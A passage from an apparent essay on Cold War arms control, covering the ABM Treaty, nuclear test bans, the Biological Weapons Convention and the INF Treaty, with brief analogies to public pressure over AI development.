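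On 6 February 1969, weeks after Richard Nixon took office, his defence secretary, Melvin Laird, halted work on Sentinel, a step Kissinger said was meant "to pull the teeth of public criticism". On 14 March Nixon replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for up to twelve sites away from the cities. The first two would protect Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. Safeguard used almost the same technology. Laird now told senators, as the protesting scientists had been saying for more than a year, that Sentinel had been potentially provocative because it could have looked like the start of a thick defence of American cities.

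Moving the sites did not end the opposition. In June 1968, before the revolt spread, the Senate had voted 52 to 34 against delaying money for ABM construction, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. By March 1969 a Nixon aide was forecasting that even the modified plan would lose 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied senators personally, and on 6 August they voted on three amendments.

The first amendment, from Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican, would have barred all spending on Safeguard, including research. It lost by 11 to 89. Smith then offered a version that did not affect money for other ABM research, and the Senate split 50 to 50. A tied amendment fails in the Senate, so Safeguard would have survived without Vice-President Spiro Agnew's casting vote, which histories often credit with saving it. The amendment would have passed if one opponent had switched sides. The third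 amendment, which would have allowed research but no deployment, lost by 49 to 51. All three counts are from Voteview.

Suburban residents probably made missile defence a national issue, and the system's weakness sustained the opposition after the sites had moved. Charles Percy, an Illinois senator who opposed the system early, was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week about it, nearly all hostile. A Pentagon study of editorials found that newspapers which had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Chicago protests started. But by August the planned sites were in remote places, and senators were mostly arguing about whether Safeguard would work. Many people inside the programme also doubted that it would. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, warned the administration that Safeguard would contribute very little militarily, even if it met every specification.

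### From a rejected bluff to a treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to defending its own capital. Kissinger apparently expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped him ask Congress for more sites, but they showed interest almost at once. Laird worried that if the news leaked, senators would see even less reason to pay for Safeguard.

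Congress had paid for sites at missile fields, but American negotiators were offering to give those up for a site in Washington that Congress did not want to fund. "We are building an area defense which we can't have," Kissinger wrote in January 1971. That March the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, who thought the idea absurd. The Americans then tried three to one, and two to one. Kissinger admitted in private that there was "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites. He wanted to keep asking for them because the administration had already requested them from Congress, and because they put pressure on Moscow.

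In April 1972 an American and two Soviet negotiators worked out the basis of an equal deal on a flight back from a skiing trip in Lapland. Days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read its terms aloud to Kissinger in Moscow, describing them as an American proposal. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty on 26 May. It allowed each side two sites, one to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. It banned defending the whole national territory and any ABM system based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Each side would check the other's compliance with its own remote monitoring ("national technical means"), such as satellite photography, and promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. A joint commission would handle complaints.

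The U.S. Army's *SMDC History* notes that when the Senate approved the treaty, the two senators who voted against it called it immoral to give up a means of defending the population. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it served the goals of fewer weapons, a steadier balance and an American advantage all at once. People who wanted a limit for different reasons could vote for the same text. In 1974 the two countries cut the allowance to one site each, because Congress would not pay for a site to defend Washington. The American site in North Dakota became fully operational in the autumn of 1975. The House of Representatives voted to close it almost immediately, after the United States had spent more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

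### Was Safeguard a bargaining chip?

Nixon claimed in his memoirs that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Jerome Wiesner, a former presidential science adviser who opposed the system, remembered Nixon telling him so just after announcing it. On this view the protesters nearly prevented the treaty, because Moscow would have had no reason to sign if the Senate had already cancelled the American programme.

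Another explanation is that Nixon settled for a treaty because he couldn't get the system. Laird told Congress in 1972 that he had accepted the limits after trying for three and a half years and concluding that Congress would never authorise the full system. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, thought the 1969 debate first made Nixon a keener supporter of ABM, but also showed him that political support would not last, which made him more willing to trade it away. Cameron (2018) likewise argues in *The Double Game* that the sudden fall in public and congressional support forced Nixon to give up the system.

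Kissinger's papers count against the idea that Nixon planned from the start to trade away the ABM system. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that a complete ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". Spinardi found no decisive evidence in the archives but concludes that Nixon at first wanted the defence for its own sake, especially against China. If Nixon had wanted only a bargaining chip, it is hard to see why he pushed to defend the population, the part of the plan that senators liked least.

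The Soviets had their own reasons to limit missile defences. Safeguard worried them, and their chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, called ABM systems destabilising. But they had also concluded that a race in missile defence was not in their interest, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviets had cut back their planned missile defences around Moscow, probably because they recognised that a determined attack could overwhelm them. The capital-only offer would let the Soviets keep what they had built and stop the Americans from building something larger.

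On 12 August 1970 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against removing money for additional Safeguard sites (Voteview). A White House aide had shown wavering senators a telegram in which the chief American negotiator called the expansion essential to the talks. But the Soviets had already welcomed a much tighter limit on ABM systems that spring, and they reaffirmed that position in August, so they did not need the extra sites as a reason to limit ABM systems.

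Nixon also wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles, and the US ABM programme may have had some value as a bargaining chip. In May 1971 Moscow, which had argued for a separate ABM deal, agreed to negotiate a freeze on offensive missiles alongside the ABM limits. This was less than Nixon wanted, and Maurer writes in *Sold Out* that the bargaining chip failed to win the concessions on offensive weapons that Nixon and Kissinger had hoped for.

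The two explanations are easier to reconcile than their supporters suggest. If the Senate had killed Safeguard in 1969, the Soviets might still have signed to prevent a later revival, but they would have had less reason to give anything in return. If the Senate had paid for all twelve sites, Nixon would have had little reason to stop. Opposition put the full system out of reach but left Nixon something to bargain with. In the terms of the earlier payoff game, Congress lowered the American payoff from racing, but not so far that Moscow could count on American restraint without offering anything in return.

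Knopf (1998), in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, studied protest against nuclear weapons more broadly. Using statistical analysis and case studies, he found that it was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks, contrary to the common view that the public only obstructs agreements or follows its leaders. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, argued that protest mainly influenced whether governments negotiated and about what, and sometimes affected ratification, but had little effect on the terms once serious talks began.

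Protests against missile-defence sites influenced the ABM Treaty only indirectly, through Congress. McNamara had raised limits with Kosygin before the suburban protests began, so the protesters did not put the idea on the agenda, and they had no say in the Helsinki negotiations. But they helped make ABM a question that senators, who controlled the money, decided for themselves. Congress affected the treaty's terms by refusing to pay for the Washington site.

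Towns that refuse data centres today are in a similar position to Westchester and Reading. A refusal slows construction, and it may also remove something Washington could have traded. The comparison is loose because private companies build most data centres and can look for another town, whereas Congress could end Safeguard by not funding it.

### What the treaty left free

The treaty did not limit MIRVs, although the United States had justified them largely as a way to get through Soviet defences. Some American agencies had wanted to ban them. Kissinger objected that a ban would leave the United States with too few warheads to retaliate after a Soviet first strike. The Americans were ready to deploy MIRVs before the treaty, and the Soviets first tested theirs in 1973.

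Supporters of the ABM Treaty argued in the Senate that limiting missile defence would lead the Soviets to stop adding long-range missiles. Sceptics of arms control stress that it did not. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, cites Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet general involved in arms control, who said the treaty instead freed the Soviet Union to concentrate its resources on a new generation of missiles with MIRVs. His account shows that a limit on one weapon can release money for another, but not that the treaty made things worse, since the Soviets might have built those missiles anyway and built more of them to beat an American defence.

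The treaty lasted thirty years. In the 1980s Ronald Reagan's officials reinterpreted it to allow space-based defences, and Bill Clinton's administration restored the stricter reading. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, describes failed negotiations to amend the treaty so that the United States could build a limited defence against a small "rogue" state or an accidental launch. George W. Bush then decided to withdraw, which the treaty permitted at six months' notice, and the United States left in 2002. Burr wrote in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, that Congress was unlikely to fight for the treaty.

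## How far did public pressure get in stopping nuclear tests?

Nuclear tests frightened people thousands of miles away because the wind carried radioactive fallout around the world, whereas missile-defence sites mainly frightened the towns next to them. Campaigns against testing began in the mid-1950s. Since then, one moratorium has collapsed and a treaty has moved most tests underground. A second moratorium has lasted, though the treaty meant to make it permanent has never entered into force.

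### Fallout and the first moratorium

At the end of February 1954 the United States exploded a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, in the Pacific. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and contributed to the death of one of them. Burr and Montford write in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003) that the US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, while its own studies raised questions about strontium-90 in food. Strontium-90 is a radioactive by-product that behaves like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones and teeth.

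In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents for their children's milk teeth. The Baby Tooth Survey eventually collected about 300,000. Its director, the physician Louise Reiss, published the first results in *Science* in 1961, showing that strontium-90 in the teeth had risen along with testing. The survey can't explain the first halt in testing, which had already begun when the survey started, but it may have helped bring about the 1963 treaty. At a White House meeting in April 1962, President John F. Kennedy seemed to be the only person who thought radiation in milk was a real problem, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department account of the negotiations.

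President Dwight Eisenhower had wanted to stop testing too, but he was reluctant to overrule the Atomic Energy Commission. He worried about foreign opinion. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his advisers in 1954. Adlai Stevenson, his Democratic opponent in 1956, argued for a test ban and lost heavily, so voters were hardly forcing Eisenhower to act.

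In 1958, a panel of scientists told Eisenhower that the United States would be ahead in nearly all classes of nuclear weapon by the end of the year, and that monitors could catch most cheating on a test ban. In March the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which made Washington look bad for continuing. In August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three stopped that autumn, after a final burst of tests. Public fear of fallout made a halt attractive, but the Soviet announcement and the scientists' advice probably had more influence on its timing.

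The halt lasted nearly three years, without a treaty. Soviet generals, the Pentagon and the American weapons laboratories all wanted to resume testing. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Moscow announced that it would test again. Kennedy ordered underground tests within a week and atmospheric tests the following spring. The four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

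There is no sign that people feared fallout less in 1961 than in 1958. But after the Soviets broke the moratorium, members of Congress and others pressed Kennedy to respond. Domestic pressure thus helped end the halt in testing that it had earlier helped start.

### Seven inspections or three

Officially, both governments wanted to ban every test, including underground ones. Seismometers could detect underground explosions, but small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. Washington therefore wanted to send inspectors to some of the Soviet sites where instruments had recorded suspicious tremors, but Moscow thought the inspectors would be spies.

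In August 1960 the Americans wanted 20 inspections a year and the Soviets offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets withdrew their offer in late 1961, then offered two or three at the end of 1962. By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their demand to seven. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would have considered six, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how the inspectors would work.

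Some of the gap came from mistakes. In late 1958 the US Air Force office that tracked foreign tests overestimated how many small earthquakes happened in the Soviet Union, which made far more inspections seem necessary. The work was so secret that outsiders took years to find the error. Then, in late 1962, the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets believed Dean had offered two to four inspections, but Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the offer he thought Dean had made, but Kennedy knew of no such offer.

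But agreeing on a number of inspections might not have been enough to secure a treaty. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." Conservative US senators demanded a system that could catch any cheating, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were deeply sceptical. If the Chiefs had testified against a treaty, it would have failed in the Senate. Moscow would therefore allow fewer inspections than Washington thought it needed for ratification, although nobody found out whether the Senate would have accepted five.

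A ban that left out underground tests avoided the quarrel. It also gave most of the public what it wanted, since underground tests release much less fallout. The campaigners' most persuasive argument had been about children's health, and a partial ban could address that concern without slowing the arms race. The Chicago physicists who talked about accidents had the same problem a few years later, since their concern could also be addressed without slowing the arms race.

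### The price of the 1963 treaty

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reduce tension. In June 1963 Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as nobody else did. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted the idea of a partial ban, which he had rejected until then. Two weeks later he told the American envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would allow no inspections. Negotiators took ten days to finish the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

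The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) called a three-environment test ban treaty militarily disadvantageous and said that only overriding nonmilitary reasons could justify it. By August the Chiefs had found such a reason, the chance to divide the Soviet Union further from China. In the *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, they supported ratification with four safeguards: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground testing, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring of the Soviets and Chinese. They also feared that the treaty would make Western publics complacent.

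The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September 1963. To win that approval, Kennedy had agreed to more nuclear testing, the activity the treaty was supposed to limit. Kreps and colleagues call such a concession a ratification premium.

Public pressure probably explains why the treaty covered the atmosphere. Kennedy also believed that he needed strong public support to get it through the Senate. Pressure explains less about why the two governments agreed that summer. The missile crisis had frightened both. Kennedy badly wanted to stop or isolate China, which was close to building a bomb, and the Soviets feared that West Germany would get one. It also helped that the Joint Chiefs had never much wanted giant bombs, which the United States could not develop without testing in the open air.

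The 1963 test ban treaty worked as a public-health measure but did little to limit weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The United States carried out 1,030 tests between 1945 and 1992 (Fernholz, 2018, *Last US nuclear weapons test took place 26 years ago today*), roughly two-thirds of them after 1963.

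Kimball and Boese argue that the treaty also weakened public pressure for a full ban by ending the most visible and offensive part of the arms race. When underground tests leaked radioactive material, Washington and Moscow kept to what the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) calls a "Gentlemen's Agreement" not to criticise each other in public. According to Department of Defense records, the Chiefs still cited the safeguards as a reason to keep testing underground in 1977, when President Carter's administration was considering a full ban. AI campaigners might face a similar outcome if they won limits on the products that bother people most while companies kept training more powerful models.

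### The production cuts of 1964

Governments also held back in ways that no mass movement had demanded. On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev both announced that they would make less material for nuclear weapons. Johnson said that, together with earlier reductions, the cuts would lower American plutonium production by 20 percent and enriched uranium production by 40 percent. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to reduce uranium production over several years. Britain announced its own plans the next day.

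The leaders had exchanged private letters about the announcements beforehand, but they signed no agreement and allowed no inspections. This was close to parallel restraint, with some coordination to make it look mutual. Both governments had budgetary reasons for restraint. The United States was already producing more than it needed, and Johnson told newspaper editors that the government shouldn't run nuclear plants merely to provide jobs. The Soviet government had other uses for the money.

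Johnson didn't need the Senate's approval, so he didn't have to make concessions to win ratification. The cuts were easy to make because each side gave up little, but for the same reason they did little to reassure the other side. The Soviet arsenal kept growing for two more decades.

### Gorbachev stops and Reagan does not

In July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced a moratorium on all nuclear tests, starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to continue it into the next year if the United States joined. President Ronald Reagan had just invited Soviet experts to measure an American test in Nevada, and he kept testing. Time reported that 46 senators, twelve of them Republicans, urged Reagan that December to resume talks on a test ban.

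The physicist Frank von Hippel, who campaigned for a ban, writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) that the Soviet moratorium had a substantial effect on Western public opinion, and that Gorbachev extended it through 1986, until pressure from his military forced him to allow tests again. By September 1987 the Soviet Union had carried out 16 tests since the moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. Public sympathy in the West had not been enough to change Reagan's policy, and Gorbachev could not continue the moratorium alone indefinitely.

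The pause did lead to an unusual experiment. In July 1986 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, arranged for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to set up seismic stations around the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan (von Hippel, 2026, *When Gorbachev and Reagan Tried to End the Nuclear Threat*). Khrushchev had refused to let in a single official inspector, but private American scientists were now recording tremors near the site without their government's involvement.

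The Soviets' agreement to monitoring undercut the old claim that they would never accept it on their territory. The monitoring didn't show that instruments could detect a very small hidden explosion, and there were no tests at the site to record during the moratorium.

### How Kazakhstan lost its test site

The strongest protest came from inside the Soviet Union. In February 1989 an underground test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, leaked radioactive gas. The Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests and founded a movement named Nevada-Semipalatinsk, after the American and Soviet test sites. More than a million people signed its petition, according to the movement.

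The Soviets carried out their last test in Kazakhstan that October. They moved testing to Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island, and after international protests they held only one test there, on 24 October 1990. On 29 August 1991 Nursultan Nazarbayev, Kazakhstan's leader, formally closed Semipalatinsk.

Unlike the protesters at the American missile-defence sites, who could only get them moved, the Kazakh campaigners deprived the Soviet state of its main test site. They had unusual advantages, though. Gorbachev had wanted to stop testing since 1985, and his reforms had made public protest possible, whereas an earlier Soviet leader could have suppressed the movement. Nazarbayev closed the site about a week after a coup in Moscow failed, when the central government was losing control of its republics.

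### Congress joins in

Gorbachev announced another one-year moratorium in October 1991. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, continued it but also signed a decree preparing to resume testing in the Arctic if the United States did not join in, according to Peace Magazine. France stopped testing in April 1992.

The US Senate responded on 3 August 1992 by voting 68 to 26 to suspend American tests for nine months and end them after September 1996. Seventeen Republicans voted for the amendment, against the wishes of their own president, George H. W. Bush. Its main sponsors were Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell. The amendment permitted up to 15 tests before the 1996 deadline, mostly for safety, and would lift the ban if another country tested after that.

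The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* reported Mitchell's argument that an American pause would strengthen Yeltsin against Russian generals who wanted to rebuild the nuclear arsenal. He was thinking about both leaders' domestic politics, much as Putnam's model suggests. The House had approved a similar measure in June by 237 to 167, too few votes to override a veto. But the sponsors had attached the ban to a $22 billion bill that paid for energy and water projects, and Bush signed it very reluctantly in October. The last American test had taken place on 23 September.

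Kazakh protesters made Soviet testing harder, the Russian halt gave American supporters of a ban a strong argument, and Congress then imposed a conditional limit on testing that the president didn't want. This sequence is probably the best evidence in the history of nuclear testing that domestic pressure in two rival countries can support mutual restraint.

However, the end of the Cold War explains much of the Senate's 1992 vote for a testing moratorium. The House had regularly voted to restrict testing, but supporters had never before won a majority in the Senate. The biggest change by 1992 was that the threat from Moscow had shrunk, and many senators who voted for the moratorium had no reason to think that Russia would race ahead.

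### Paying the laboratories not to test

The weapons laboratories still wanted to use their 15 tests. In the spring of 1993 President Bill Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited outside experts, including von Hippel, to question them. Von Hippel doubted that the tests were necessary. He remembers Al Narath, the director of Sandia National Laboratories, telling O'Leary in effect that the laboratories could agree with her if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

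O'Leary took the case against testing to the White House. The defense secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs all disagreed with her, but Clinton extended the moratorium in July. The government then guaranteed the nuclear weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year, some of which paid for powerful computers that simulated explosions. In 1963 the laboratories had demanded more underground tests in return for their support, but thirty years later they accepted money and equipment instead.

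Clinton had warned that the United States would prepare to resume testing if another country tested. China tested in October 1993, the first of eight explosions before it stopped in July 1996, and France carried out six in 1995 and 1996. The United States, Russia and Britain still did not test. Another reason for Clinton's restraint was that he wanted other countries to renew their promise not to build nuclear weapons. According to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021), many of them had long treated a full test ban as proof that the nuclear powers were keeping their side of the bargain.

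### The treaty that never took force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. Ratification needed 67 votes.

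Opponents doubted that the laboratories could keep warheads reliable without testing, and that monitors could detect small secret tests by Russia or others. Party politics mattered at least as much. Fifty of the 54 Republicans voted against the treaty. Senator Jon Kyl had quietly secured their votes in advance, and the majority leader, Trent Lott, allowed too little time for supporters to rouse the public. Kennedy had spent weeks campaigning for a treaty about fallout, but Clinton's treaty would change nothing voters could notice, since American testing had already stopped.

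The defeat resembles what Putnam calls involuntary defection, but the United States still did not resume testing. The moratorium survived because it didn't need a vote, though it remained fragile because it could also be ended without one.

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia said it was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty but never ratified it, and that it would not test unless the United States did. After the withdrawal, the treaty needed nine more ratifications to take effect, including those of the United States and China.

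### Testing policy at the end of 2026

In October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the testing of nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The Hoover Institution noted that his energy secretary then said these tests would not be nuclear explosions, while other officials suggested that they might be. In November Vladimir Putin said Russia would respond in kind to any American test. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said the United States was ready to match low-yield tests that he accused Russia and China of conducting in secret, but gave no date (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*).

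Washington's main accusation is that China tested a weapon at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, treats this as established. He cites Yeaw, who puts the tremor at magnitude 2.75 and thinks China could have muffled a much larger explosion by setting it off in a big underground cavity. China calls the accusation "outright lies". Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the treaty, argues in *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that data from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive.

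Negotiators in 1960 were also arguing about how to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to visit a suspicious site at short notice, but only once it is in force. The United States and China have not ratified it, so they cannot use these inspections to settle their dispute.

The United States and China may find an alternative to renewed nuclear testing. Their officials have discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, an idea China raised first, according to a CNN report cited in CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The United States also set off a non-nuclear explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). As of October, none of the three powers had openly resumed nuclear testing.

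Kimball expects substantial public and congressional opposition if Trump tries to resume nuclear testing. The weapons laboratories may matter as much as the public. The government pays them to maintain warheads without exploding them, and Jill Hruby, a former head of the agency that oversees the laboratories, says that work doesn't require low-yield tests, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

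## What happened when only one side's public could press its government?

For most of the Cold War, Americans and West Europeans could campaign against their own governments' weapons, and Soviet citizens could not. Two arms-control agreements made under that imbalance turned out very differently. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them in 1972, then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1987 the two countries agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and inspectors from each side watched the other destroy them.

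### Nixon gives up germ weapons

Biological weapons spread germs such as anthrax, or toxins, which are poisons that living things produce, but the American controversy of the late 1960s was mostly about gas. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah, near a range where the Army had tested nerve agent from an aircraft, and the Army was slow to accept blame. Critics also attacked the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and an Army plan to carry old gas munitions across the country and dump them at sea. In July 1969 nerve agent leaked at an American base on Okinawa and sickened more than twenty people.

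By then a review had begun at the request of Melvin Laird, the defence secretary who had halted Sentinel that February. *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, from the Office of the Historian, lists his memorandum. On 25 November Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, even for retaliation. He added toxins the following February. He kept the chemical weapons that had caused most of the trouble, and promised only that the United States would not use lethal gas first.

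Public anger probably explains why the review happened in 1969, but it explains the result less well. Germ weapons work slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that a cheap weapon able to kill whole cities would mostly help countries too poor to build nuclear ones. Nixon could satisfy some critics by giving up weapons that few of his advisers badly wanted.

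The US biological weapons worked. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort. The United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but continued to research defences.

### A ban without inspectors

Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Moscow wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

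Washington didn't press for more. Inspectors would have had trouble telling weapons work from vaccine work, and American officials thought that a country that cheated would gain little against one with nuclear weapons.

In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Together with the military laboratories, it eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons and tried to breed antibiotic-resistant strains. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's claim to have ended the American programme and assumed that the Americans had just hidden it better.

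In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and the secret police took the hospital records. Sheep deaths in Utah had led to hearings in Congress, but there was no public campaign over Sverdlovsk because the people who might have started one did not know what had happened. American officials suspected a leak within a year but could not prove it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

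### What it cost to stop alone

The United States lost its stockpile and, over time, the people who knew how to make one. It also lost any leverage the programme might have given it in negotiations over inspections. That leverage was perhaps small, since Soviet leaders in 1972 were refusing foreign inspectors for every other kind of weapon too.

The United States didn't lose its ability to deter an attack, and there is no sign that the Soviet Union gained any diplomatic or military advantage from twenty years of cheating. In the earlier payoff game, the penalty for holding back alone was small because nuclear weapons served the same purpose. Washington could therefore accept the risk of being wrong about Moscow, but a government that sees AI as decisive could not accept that risk with a rival.

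This history is weaker evidence than it looks that unilateral restraint tempts a rival to race, though opponents of such restraint sometimes treat it as proof. The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s, and if Alibek was right about his colleagues, they didn't believe the United States was holding back, so they weren't exploiting its restraint. The more awkward finding is that American restraint was real, publicly announced and expensive, yet reassured nobody who mattered on the Soviet side.

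### The missile protests

The missile dispute began in 1976, when the Soviet Union started to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe but not the American mainland. In December 1979 NATO decided to start deploying 572 American missiles in Western Europe in late 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. The American missiles would include the Pershing II, which could hit Soviet targets in under 15 minutes.

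Some 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn in October 1981. In the United States, the researcher Randall Forsberg had launched the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, which asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how the campaign spread from peace groups to churches, professional bodies and unions, and won the backing of most of the public. On 12 June 1982, perhaps a million people rallied for disarmament in New York. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened, nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but that autumn the Senate rejected a freeze.

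The Reagan administration treated the campaign as a serious threat. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, told Wittner for *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that he had run a White House group whose members each had to make at least four trips in thirty days to speak to colleges, radio shows and civic clubs. Reagan publicly claimed that Soviet agents had started the freeze movement.

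In a speech on 18 November 1981, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types. Thomas Graham, then a senior arms-control official, told Wittner that the administration made the offer to ensure that the talks failed and deployment went ahead, though other officials denied this. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, hesitated to back it because he feared the Soviets would accept. That night, a State Department official told a British campaigner, with a chuckle, that the government had taken the idea from her movement's banners.

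Moscow refused, and NATO deployed. Helmut Kohl won the West German election of March 1983 after promising not to give in to pressure from street protests. The first missiles arrived in November despite the movement's efforts to stop them, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

### How the zero option came true

Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he accepted the zero option for Europe, but only as part of a package that also limited the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. Reagan refused the package.

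In February 1987 Gorbachev "untied" intermediate-range missiles from the other arms control issues and offered a separate treaty on them. The argument that persuaded him was largely about American politics. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) includes a memorandum that his adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote on 25 February. Yakovlev reasoned that the right wing was running the administration and that a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened Reagan. He concluded that Moscow would have to make a large offer soon if it wanted any agreement before Reagan left office. He also worried about opinion in Europe, because the Soviet Union was about to resume nuclear testing. The next day the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, agreed.

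Yakovlev saw a weakened U.S. president and advised moving quickly, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty for his own reasons and a later president might have been harder to deal with. That is nearly the opposite of what people fear a rival will do, which is to see trouble in the other country and wait. A Soviet leader who didn't want a treaty could have taken the same facts as a reason to wait.

The offer put Western governments in a difficult position. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later admitted that she had gone along with the zero option hoping Moscow would never accept it. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, thought withdrawing it now would be "political dynamite". State Department historians write in *Milestones* that European public opinion far preferred the zero option and that this was decisive in getting NATO governments to agree to it.

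Kohl had the hardest choice because West Germany owned 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles, for which the Americans held the warheads, and Moscow insisted that they be eliminated too. In June he said the missiles had nothing to do with the talks, but on 26 August he agreed to give them up. Philipp Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, argues that Kohl was yielding to German voters, though he seemed to be yielding to foreign pressure. In September 1983, 53 percent of West Germans told pollsters they feared a threat from the East. In 1987, 63 percent saw no such threat. Kohl's party had just lost ground in two state elections, his coalition partners had come out for disarmament, and activists were planning to blockade the missile depots that autumn.

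Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. These made up only 3 to 4 percent of the world's nuclear arsenals (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021), and the treaty did not require either side to destroy the warheads.

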